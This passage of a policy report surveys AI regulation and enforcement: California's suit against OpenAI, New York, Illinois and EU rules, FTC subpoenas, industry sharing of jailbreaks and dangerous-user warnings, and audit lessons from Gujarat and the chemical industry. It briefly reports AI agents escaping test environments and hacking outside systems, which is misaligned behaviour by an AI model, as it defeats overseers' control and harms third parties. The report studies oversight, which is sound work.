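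OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said the company takes misalignment seriously and would continue to share information with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The older laws have advantages for the state. SB 53 provides for a capped fine after a violation, whereas Bonta is also seeking a court order that could make OpenAI change how it tests models. The nuisance claim also doesn't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. But public nuisance law contains no technical standard for isolating an AI model during a test, so a judge would have to decide what precautions were reasonable, with competing experts and little precedent. A detailed safety rule would make such a case simpler.

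The investigation also shows how hard it can be to obtain evidence without routine access. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the November complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

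OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A government with legal powers can therefore extract important facts, but California started its formal investigation only after a serious attack. Under SB 53, the state could not readily have sent in an inspector to learn about earlier incidents.

Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, so private groups have looked for another way into court. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and ask for a court order, which may matter more than a fine. Their case is much broader than a complaint about one missing document, so it may be harder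 to prove.

### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditors

New York's law gives more responsibility to a specialized agency. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will administer the law and enforce some of its duties against large developers, while the state's attorney general will enforce others.

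A large developer will have to file a disclosure statement with DFS before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that large developers will share the cost of administering these disclosures, which gives the office some funding that doesn't depend on a yearly political decision. The office's power to make rules could also let New York update its requirements without passing a new law. The law has not yet taken effect, so it is still uncertain how closely the office will examine developers.

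Illinois has added the independent check that SB 53 lacks. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. No other state had required this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits will not begin until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duty to have a framework also starts then, a year after the rules on state disclosures and whistleblowers.

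Auditors will have a right to all material reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of documents the company published. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that a developer may impose security and confidentiality rules, and that the auditor must report on whether the developer "substantially complied". This access could have settled whether OpenAI had assigned its missing risk tiers.

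The auditor still measures a company against rules that the company wrote, and a hired auditor can interpret the word "substantially" generously. Illinois's attorney general can seek penalties, but these have the same low limits as New York's, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### The European Commission's powers

European officials can intervene more directly. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to meet basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for providers.

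Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting developers and others, or by using another adequate method. The EU therefore gives companies some of the flexibility that the Carnegie paper recommends, but it starts from public duties rather than companies' own promises.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Under the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model through an API or to its source code. It can fine a company that refuses, so the company has less to gain by withholding evidence than by declining an evaluator's request for voluntary access.

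The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

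Some lawyers argue that such tests fall outside the AI Act because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. That would leave a serious gap, since some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission might argue that it stopped applying when the agents reached real systems. But that limit was meant for planned trials, not accidental escapes. California's law is clearer because it explicitly requires large developers to manage the risks of using models internally.

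The EU's maximum fine is large enough to affect a company's decisions, but the Commission may not impose it, and a first violation would probably bring a much smaller fine. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model from the EU, lost sales and reputational damage could cost the company more than the fine. Withdrawal would also address the continuing danger, since a fine alone leaves the model in use.

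### The federal inquiry and the Joint Commitment

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI models, though a broad AI bill is before Congress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has begun to use its general powers instead.

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

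Investigators who can compel testimony may learn more than a researcher reading public documents, particularly where a company's public assurances differ from its internal records. But the FTC is investigating possible deception and unfairness to consumers, and a company can run a very dangerous test without deceiving its customers. The FTC has not yet established that either company broke the law.

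Meanwhile, the White House has asked companies for more promises through its September 2026 Joint Commitment, which has deadlines on December 31 and January 31. In early October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described the plan as a "self-regulatory safety framework" laid out by President Donald Trump and reported that companies were beginning to adopt it.

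The Joint Commitment is voluntary, so missing a deadline does not itself break the law. Companies' 2023 commitments to the White House were also voluntary, and researchers later found public proof for only about half of the actions they looked for. A company might face an FTC case for deception if it falsely claimed to have met the new deadlines, or a penalty under SB 53 if the false claim concerned catastrophic risk, but it would face neither for openly declining to take part.

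Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where a federal law overrides it, and the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A federal law could replace the states' rules with stronger ones, or it could remove California's penalties and Illinois's audits without an equivalent.

### Developers and users outside the laws

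Some developers of very capable models fall outside the main state requirements. Under GovBuddy's text of SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and earns no more than $500 million must publish basic information and report critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. The law's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company could neglect these duties without facing them.

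The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a well-funded startup could train one of the world's most powerful models before it had enough revenue to qualify. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but the legislature would still have to act on its advice. California could sue a foreign developer that offered its model in the state, but might struggle to collect a fine if the company had no property in the United States.

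SB 53 also does little about ordinary misuse. OpenAI decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker to the police before the law took effect, but the law would not have required a report. A person with a gun carried out the attack, which killed eight people, far fewer than the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. A provider that bans someone for planning such an attack has no duty under SB 53 to warn the police or another AI company.

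## Pooled reporting of dangerous users: banks, child protection and AI

An AI company that bans a dangerous user may be the only organization that knows about the danger. It could warn its competitors, who could then look for the same person on their services, and the police, who could investigate. US law rarely requires either warning, but it has long required technology companies to report child sexual abuse material and banks to report certain transactions.

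### What AI companies already share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about three subjects, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* defines:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks.
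- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

A person who asks a chatbot for help planning a shooting doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, because "threats" here means threats to the models. A company could share the jailbreak the person used, and its competitors could then block it, but they wouldn't learn who had tried it.

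The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have harmless or harmful purposes. This work could improve every member's classifiers. The update does not mention a warning about any particular user. The Forum intends to try sharing with other AI developers, which matters because xAI and the Chinese companies are not members.

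The best-documented exchange of information about users protects the companies' own models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Each loses business if a competitor copies its model and sells the copy cheaply.

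Stopping this copying may benefit the public too. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the model openly, no one can cut off criminals who use it. Still, a company gains directly when its rivals help it stop copying, and gains much less from warning them about someone who endangers strangers.

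Anthropic sometimes shares information about dangerous users. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases of people using Claude to work on conventional weapons. Where these people were also active on other platforms, Anthropic passed its findings to "industry counterparts" so they could act. In a separate case, Anthropic gave government authorities intelligence about an Iran-linked user tracking US naval forces.

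One of the weapons cases involved a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with public and private partners. The group had already built simulation tools that worked offline, so a ban alone could not end the project. A government might be able to find the group or cut off its supplies.

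These cases show that companies can already warn each other and governments about dangerous users. But Anthropic shares intelligence only "where appropriate", by its own judgment, and no general rule requires the recipient to respond. OpenAI reportedly suspended accounts that had asked about biological weapons but did not notify the authorities, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026). That page is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of press reports, but OpenAI did make the same choice about the Tumbler Ridge attacker in 2025.

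### How providers report child sexual abuse material

A US provider that finds child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse for such reports. The law does not require the provider to search for the material.

Most detection of known images relies on perceptual hashes, short codes calculated from an image that a computer can compare without a person looking at it. NCMEC helps companies share these codes, so once one company identifies an image, the others can recognize it. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) explains that this works well partly because the same few hundred thousand images have historically recirculated.

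OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the same period, it received 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. The reports show that a company may search on a large scale even when the law only requires it to report what it finds. The total doesn't measure how many offenders OpenAI identified, since one person can upload many images.

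A clearinghouse can also receive more reports than it can handle. NCMEC received over 20 million in 2024. In 2023, a single viral meme caused its first day with a million reports, which staff could manage only because software grouped the duplicates. Kelley and colleagues note that experts worry generative AI could produce a similar number of images that are all different. Hash matching would not detect new images, and grouping duplicates would not reduce the number of reports to review.

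AI misuse would be harder to report in this way. Child sexual abuse material is illegal in almost every country, and an image often matches a known one. A question about poisons, however, may be innocent, and matching it to an earlier question would not show whether it is. Technology companies do share a database of hashes for terrorist and violent extremist material, although countries define extremism differently. In early 2024 it held over 2.3 million hashes covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. Like NCMEC's hashes, these identify content, so a company cannot use them to check whether another company has banned a new customer.

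### Lantern and warnings about accounts

Lantern, a program that the industry group Tech Coalition launched in 2023, comes closer to what AI companies would need. It lets competing companies warn one another about accounts involved in child sexual exploitation. The process has four steps:

1. A company finds abuse on its own service and acts against it.
2. It uploads a "signal", such as a web link, a hash or an account detail, with a label for the type of abuse.
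3. Other companies check whether the signal matches anything on their services.
4. A company that finds a match investigates, and acts only if the user has broken its own rules.

Lantern does not ban anyone automatically. Participants shared 983,602 signals in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Most were links and hashes, and only 6,941 (0.7 percent) were pieces of account information. Companies reported acting against about 31,500 accounts as a result, not counting any that the company sharing the signal had dealt with. One signal can expose several accounts. For instance, the file-storage service MEGA closed four because of one link to its service.

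In another case, Meta investigated a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced girls into producing sexual images. The gaming company Roblox used Meta's signals to find alternate accounts belonging to someone it had already banned. A competitor's warning can help a company recognize a returning user, which OpenAI failed to do before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

Payment companies can see a different part of the crime. In one investigation, Block, which runs Cash App, used Meta's signals to identify 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Law enforcement later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to multiple arrests. The case also depended on Meta's report to NCMEC and on a police investigation that had already begun, so the arrests were not due to Lantern alone.

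The Tech Coalition's figures for 2025 come from 26 companies that reported their own results. The figures could leave out some successes, and they don't show how many warnings were wrong. Companies deleted 44,210 of their signals during the year, including 453 pieces of account information, but some deletions were scheduled removals of old data.

Before Lantern launched, the consulting organization BSR assessed its effects on human rights and warned that smaller companies might rely on shared signals and neglect their own monitoring. Some participants also worried that signals would arrive without enough context to judge them. Lantern now requires annual training. Companies must also take extra care when the apparent offender is a minor, usually by warning only the company directly affected.

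OpenAI already belongs to Lantern, an exchange through which participants can share account details. Lantern had 35 participants when the Tech Coalition last updated its list. Extending this kind of sharing to violence or weapons would still require agreement on a much less clearly defined set of offenses.

### What banks must record and report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts. Banks also file suspicious activity reports when something about a customer or payment looks wrong.

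Banks' identity records let investigators connect a payment to a person, but an AI company may have only an email address, especially for a free account. Banks can also use an amount of money as a clear threshold for reporting, while AI companies have no comparable measure of how dangerous a conversation is. If AI companies had to report every flag, the police in the earlier example of a billion users would receive about 1,100 reports for each dangerous person.

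A bank can see who paid whom but may not know why. A transfer to a blackmailer can look like any other until a social media company shares evidence of the threat. Financial companies in Lantern told the Tech Coalition that the program's signals had exposed payments they would otherwise have missed for sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images. Western Union found these leads particularly useful because law enforcement sent it very few about sextortion. More reports from banks to the government would not by themselves supply evidence of the threats behind such payments.

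| System | What companies pass on | Who receives it | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Mainly jailbreaks, other flaws and safety methods | Other members | Nothing, since sharing is voluntary |
| Child-protection reports | Child sexual abuse material | NCMEC | A report of anything found, but no search |
| Lantern | Links, hashes, keywords and account details | Other participating companies | Nothing, since sharing is voluntary |
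| Bank reporting | Large or suspicious transactions | The government | Customer records and reports |

### US privacy law and the incentive not to look

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the main US statute on the privacy of electronic messages, restricts when companies can read or disclose users' communications. *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (de Mello Barreto, 2025), explains that the Act has several exceptions. A company may read messages with the user's consent, in the ordinary course of business, or to protect its own rights and property. Companies usually seek consent through their privacy policies, though lawyers often question whether this is enough.

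The police can obtain messages through legal process, such as a warrant. A provider can also disclose them voluntarily if it reasonably believes that someone faces an immediate danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, an "imminent and credible" risk, resembles this emergency exception. The exception does not require a provider to call the police, and it less clearly covers a user who seems likely to become violent in several months.

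The Fourth Amendment creates a further difficulty for lawmakers. It limits searches by the government, but generally not searches that a private company chooses to make. A company's search can lose this exemption if the government encourages it or takes part in it. Federal appeals courts have upheld the duty to report child sexual abuse material because companies remain free not to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching."

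A law that made AI companies report the dangerous users they find would therefore be easier to defend than one that made them monitor every conversation. But a company can avoid a duty to report by detecting less. Meta reports abuse material it detects on public Facebook feeds, whereas encryption prevents it from detecting such material on WhatsApp. De Mello Barreto suggests that AI companies could similarly move models onto users' devices, or use encryption that lets a model process messages its provider cannot read.

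OpenAI's 126,597 reports are evidence that a reporting duty doesn't always have this effect. Reports of violent conversations could be different, because the company would have to make an uncertain judgment each time and might face a lawsuit over each mistake. Legal protection for reports made in good faith would reduce that risk, but it would also give companies less reason to worry about the people they report wrongly, so it would need to exclude careless reports.

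Lawmakers might instead require AI companies to keep records, as banks must. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records directly and because the law covered particular kinds of transactions. In 1976 the court went further and held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they give to a bank.

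Later decisions have protected digital records more strongly. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about cell phone location records, the Supreme Court considered how revealing the records were, how much they covered, and whether people could avoid creating them. Conversations with a chatbot can expose fears and relationships that a bank statement would not. However, people choose to type them, which weakens the comparison with a phone that records its location automatically. That difference will shrink as companies build AI into ordinary software. A broad duty to store everyone's conversations could therefore fail in court even though the equivalent duty for banks survived.

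### Data protection and competition law

Sharing between companies raises other legal problems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets strict rules for handling personal data, as US law does for health information. Companies such as Microsoft keep some of their AI services separate partly to comply with these rules. One service may then be unable to send a suspicious prompt to another in the same company (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025, *BinaryShield*), and sending it to a competitor would be harder still.

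Competition law is an obstacle to pooled reporting because rivals can use shared information to fix prices or exclude others. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law, but they did not extend this reassurance to information that could reveal business details or affect prices. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, argues that this gap has made AI companies cautious about sharing information, since investigating distillation may involve large amounts of customer data.

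Antitrust law has not entirely stopped AI labs from sharing information. The Forum says its arrangements comply with it, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what members could exchange. A legal exemption would help, but it should be narrow, because the largest AI companies could use a common list of banned customers to shut out a startup that competes with them. This is a practical concern in distillation cases, where the people these companies accuse of misuse are often competitors.

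Sharing a warning could also create new legal duties for the sender. In slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum advised against schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report to the government. If companies feared that every message to a competitor might set a deadline for reporting to a regulator, they would probably send fewer messages. But a channel that never leads to a report would let members discuss a serious danger among themselves without informing the authorities.

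### A clearinghouse for AI

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among critical infrastructure sectors. The proposed center is not designed to pool reports of dangerous users. In February 2026 a senior US cybersecurity official said there was no timeline for creating it.

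*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) criticizes the government's version for focusing on organizations that use AI and leaving out those that develop it. The paper proposes including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with cloud companies and agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. The companies would report attacks, and the agencies would tell them which foreign groups were responsible. The paper also calls for an explicit antitrust exemption for sharing information about attacks specific to AI, such as secretly corrupting a model's training data.

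This design would bring in cloud companies, which can see some uses of a model that its developer cannot. It would also let information flow from the government to the companies, whereas NCMEC mainly collects reports. But Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with attacks on AI systems, while a center for dangerous users would have to handle private conversations, and the FBI's involvement would make wrongful reports more serious. Meserole prefers to build on existing channels because companies already trust them and new institutions take time. That is a good argument for using those channels to share jailbreaks, but they have no settled procedure for a user who threatens strangers.

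### Identity checks for risky abilities

A clearinghouse can warn AI companies about a person only if the companies can recognize that person. AI companies already offer some advanced cybersecurity abilities mainly to trusted users, through programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. They could require proof of identity for abilities like these and leave ordinary chat open to everyone. A person banned by one company would then need someone else's documents to get the same abilities from another company.

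This would not have affected the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who had no apparent need for specialized abilities. Covering such cases would mean checking every chatbot user's identity, which would exclude people without documents and discourage questions about embarrassing or politically dangerous subjects.

Criminals can also use someone else's access. Anthropic found that hackers had stolen a company's API key, the code that gives its software access to a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A check on the customer would have identified the company, not the hackers, and a hasty warning might have put the company on the list of dangerous users. Another user, in Iran, spread work across free accounts in 16 single-member organizations.

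Identity records are worth stealing. In the same threat report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. An AI company could reduce this risk by having a separate service confirm a customer's identity without sharing the documents, although that service would then become the target.

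### Fingerprints of harmful prompts

BinaryShield is designed to share information about an attack without revealing the text or the user. It first removes names, account numbers and other personal details from a suspicious prompt. A language model then converts the remaining text into numbers that represent its meaning, and BinaryShield records only whether each number is positive. In the main tests, this produced a string of 768 ones and zeros.

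Finally, BinaryShield flips some of those digits at random. It keeps each digit with probability

p = e^α ÷ (e^α + 1)

where a smaller α gives more privacy. With α at 2, p is about 0.88, so roughly 92 of the 768 digits change. Two random strings would differ in about 384 places. A service that receives a fingerprint compares it with those of its own past prompts and investigates any that are similar enough.

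Gill and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase known attacks, then tested whether BinaryShield could match the paraphrases to the originals. At this setting, it found 95 percent of the true matches, and 92 percent of the matches it reported were correct. The figures for SimHash, an older method, were 80 and 75 percent respectively. With α reduced to 0.25, the extra noise produced 821 false matches, compared with 36 when α was 3.

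The 92 percent figure would not hold on a real service because the test contained equal numbers of matching and unrelated pairs. The figure implies that BinaryShield wrongly matched about 8 percent of unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing one fingerprint with a million unrelated prompts would produce more than 80,000 false matches. A stricter matching rule would reduce false matches but miss more attacks. In a more realistic simulation, with a few attacks hidden among up to 100,000 prompts, BinaryShield's reported accuracy was 79.2 percent.

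Microsoft researchers designed BinaryShield for separate services within one organization and tested it on existing collections of prompts, not in live use between competitors. Companies would also have to use the same language model to create compatible fingerprints. Nobody can simply read a prompt from its fingerprint, but anyone with the same software could guess a sentence, fingerprint it and see whether it matched, because the system has to allow such comparisons to work.

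These fingerprints work well for jailbreaks, which people copy and reuse. They would be much less useful against someone who describes a plan in their own words, and a company could not use them to recognize that two different prompts came from the same person.

### Appeals and the danger of a shared blacklist

A mistaken ban does much more harm if other companies copy it automatically. If four competitors instead review the case and each wrongly agrees one time in ten, the person has about a 66 percent chance of keeping access to all four. This is a strong reason to copy Lantern's rule against automatic enforcement, provided that the reviews are independent. But staff may be inclined to agree with a ban if they see that a respected competitor imposed it.

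Lantern's rule also has a drawback. A dangerous person who has just opened an account at a second company may not have broken its rules yet, so a warning from the first company would justify closer attention but not a ban. Closer attention may be enough for a suspected scammer, but it is much less reassuring when the first company caught the person trying to make a biological weapon.

A person wrongly named would need to know that a warning exists, see the reason for it and have someone other than the original investigator reconsider it. If the appeal succeeds, every company that received the warning should be told. In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, so a correction depends on the organization that made the mistake. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and a shared list without prompt corrections could have spread many of those errors to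 other companies. Notification would need exceptions, since telling a genuine suspect about a police report could let them destroy evidence.

A warning can also cover too many people. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing a swarm of attack drones, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Sharing all nine might help competitors recognize the group, but they would need to know what each account had been used for.

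BSR has described access to financial services as a gateway to other rights, because people without it struggle to own property or take part in economic life. The same could become true of AI as employers and schools come to expect people to use it. If several leading AI companies refused to serve someone, that person might have trouble doing a job.

### Weighing the benefit against surveillance

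Sharing warnings between AI companies would make it harder for a dangerous user to move to another provider, though some companies would not take part. Warnings about the few users who could do the most harm would be the most useful, so a system could concentrate on those users and still provide much of the benefit.

De Mello Barreto proposes limits on monitoring and reporting. Automated systems would look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Companies could send the government only flagged conversations, and they would delete collected data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it. The police could not use the material to pursue lesser crimes. An independent board would watch for gradual expansion of the monitoring, and people could sue if anyone improperly accessed or shared their data.

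The right to sue matters because officials can remove safeguards that exist only in software. According to Anthropic, one of its users built a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The user designed it to get around a law requiring a court order for certain records, and removed the warrant check from the part that wrote reports on individual phone numbers. A democratic government would face more resistance, but after a frightening attack it too might be tempted to search an existing store of private conversations.

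Catastrophic misuse is also too narrow a category to cover the Tumbler Ridge attack. Expanding it to include credible plans to kill particular people or attack a particular place would bring in more cases and more mistakes. A company could limit those mistakes by reporting only cases that trained staff had investigated, with the relevant messages and an explanation of why the staff were concerned. It would report urgent threats to the police and give competitors enough information to recognize the person, but not the whole conversation.

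Such a system would involve much less surveillance than sending every classifier flag to a central database, but it would still depend on at least one company looking carefully enough to find the person first.

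## What other industries show about audits and self-regulation

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire outside auditors from 2028. For decades, companies in older industries have hired auditors or promised to police one another, and researchers have measured how well some of these arrangements work. The best evidence comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

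In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to cause serious pollution. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their results to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could withdraw that certification over false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors routinely underreported pollution. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper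 one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

The economists and the regulator tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for the new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. During 2009 and 2010, the factories in the new system had different rules:

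1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

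Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories in the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Average payment per audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
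| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for dust from their boilers, but re-checks found 59 percent above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

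A score just inside a limit, like that of xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking on the company's honesty test, may be accurate. A factory in Gujarat could also have aimed to pass narrowly, so nobody could have told from the audit reports alone whether a reading just under the limit was real. The researchers could tell that auditors were inventing numbers because someone else had measured the same chimneys.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories in the new system, where a factory could no longer dismiss them and someone might repeat their measurements. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

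About six months after the last audits, an independent survey measured the factories' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28 percent. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could have been chance. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

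The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator's record suggests that honest reports changed behavior only where they were likely to bring a serious penalty. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time. For pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. An accurate audit of an AI developer may similarly have little effect where fines are as low as those in Illinois.

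The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. When accuracy pay began in the second year, pollution levels reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those in the old one, which suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. There was also tentative evidence that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a recent re-check. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and still made up the readings.

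The new system cost about $1,300 per factory and, by a rough estimate, produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat adopted a version of it statewide in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't steer a factory toward a lenient auditor, and factories pay a fixed fee. National rules introduced in 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). They bar auditors from projects to which they have personal, financial or professional links, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. However, the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

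Illinois's AI law starts with companies hiring their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Paying auditors centrally and re-checking their work without warning would be fairly easy to copy. Random assignment would be harder, because it relied on dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, while only a handful of evaluators can currently inspect a leading AI developer. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as in finance.

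The more serious difference is that researchers have no standard method for measuring the risk that a company will lose control of a model, whereas two competent teams can sample the same wastewater by a standard method and expect similar results. Rechecking a company's model tests could still expose a misreported score.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could close factories. The US chemical industry tried to improve its members' conduct without outside auditors or any penalty it was willing to use.

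In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, since most people did not distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The main US trade association responded with the Responsible Care program and made participation a condition of membership.

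The program had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which specified activities rather than results. A member had to work continually to reduce waste, for example, but it set its own target. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that a company could have satisfied this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes but had never done so.

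AI safety frameworks leave developers similar freedom, but the chemical industry is easier to study because federal law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox used these reports to compare emissions by members of the program and non-members at 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production.

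Members were dirtier than similar companies when the program began, though they may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. They then improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison, but the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. This is fairly good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down.

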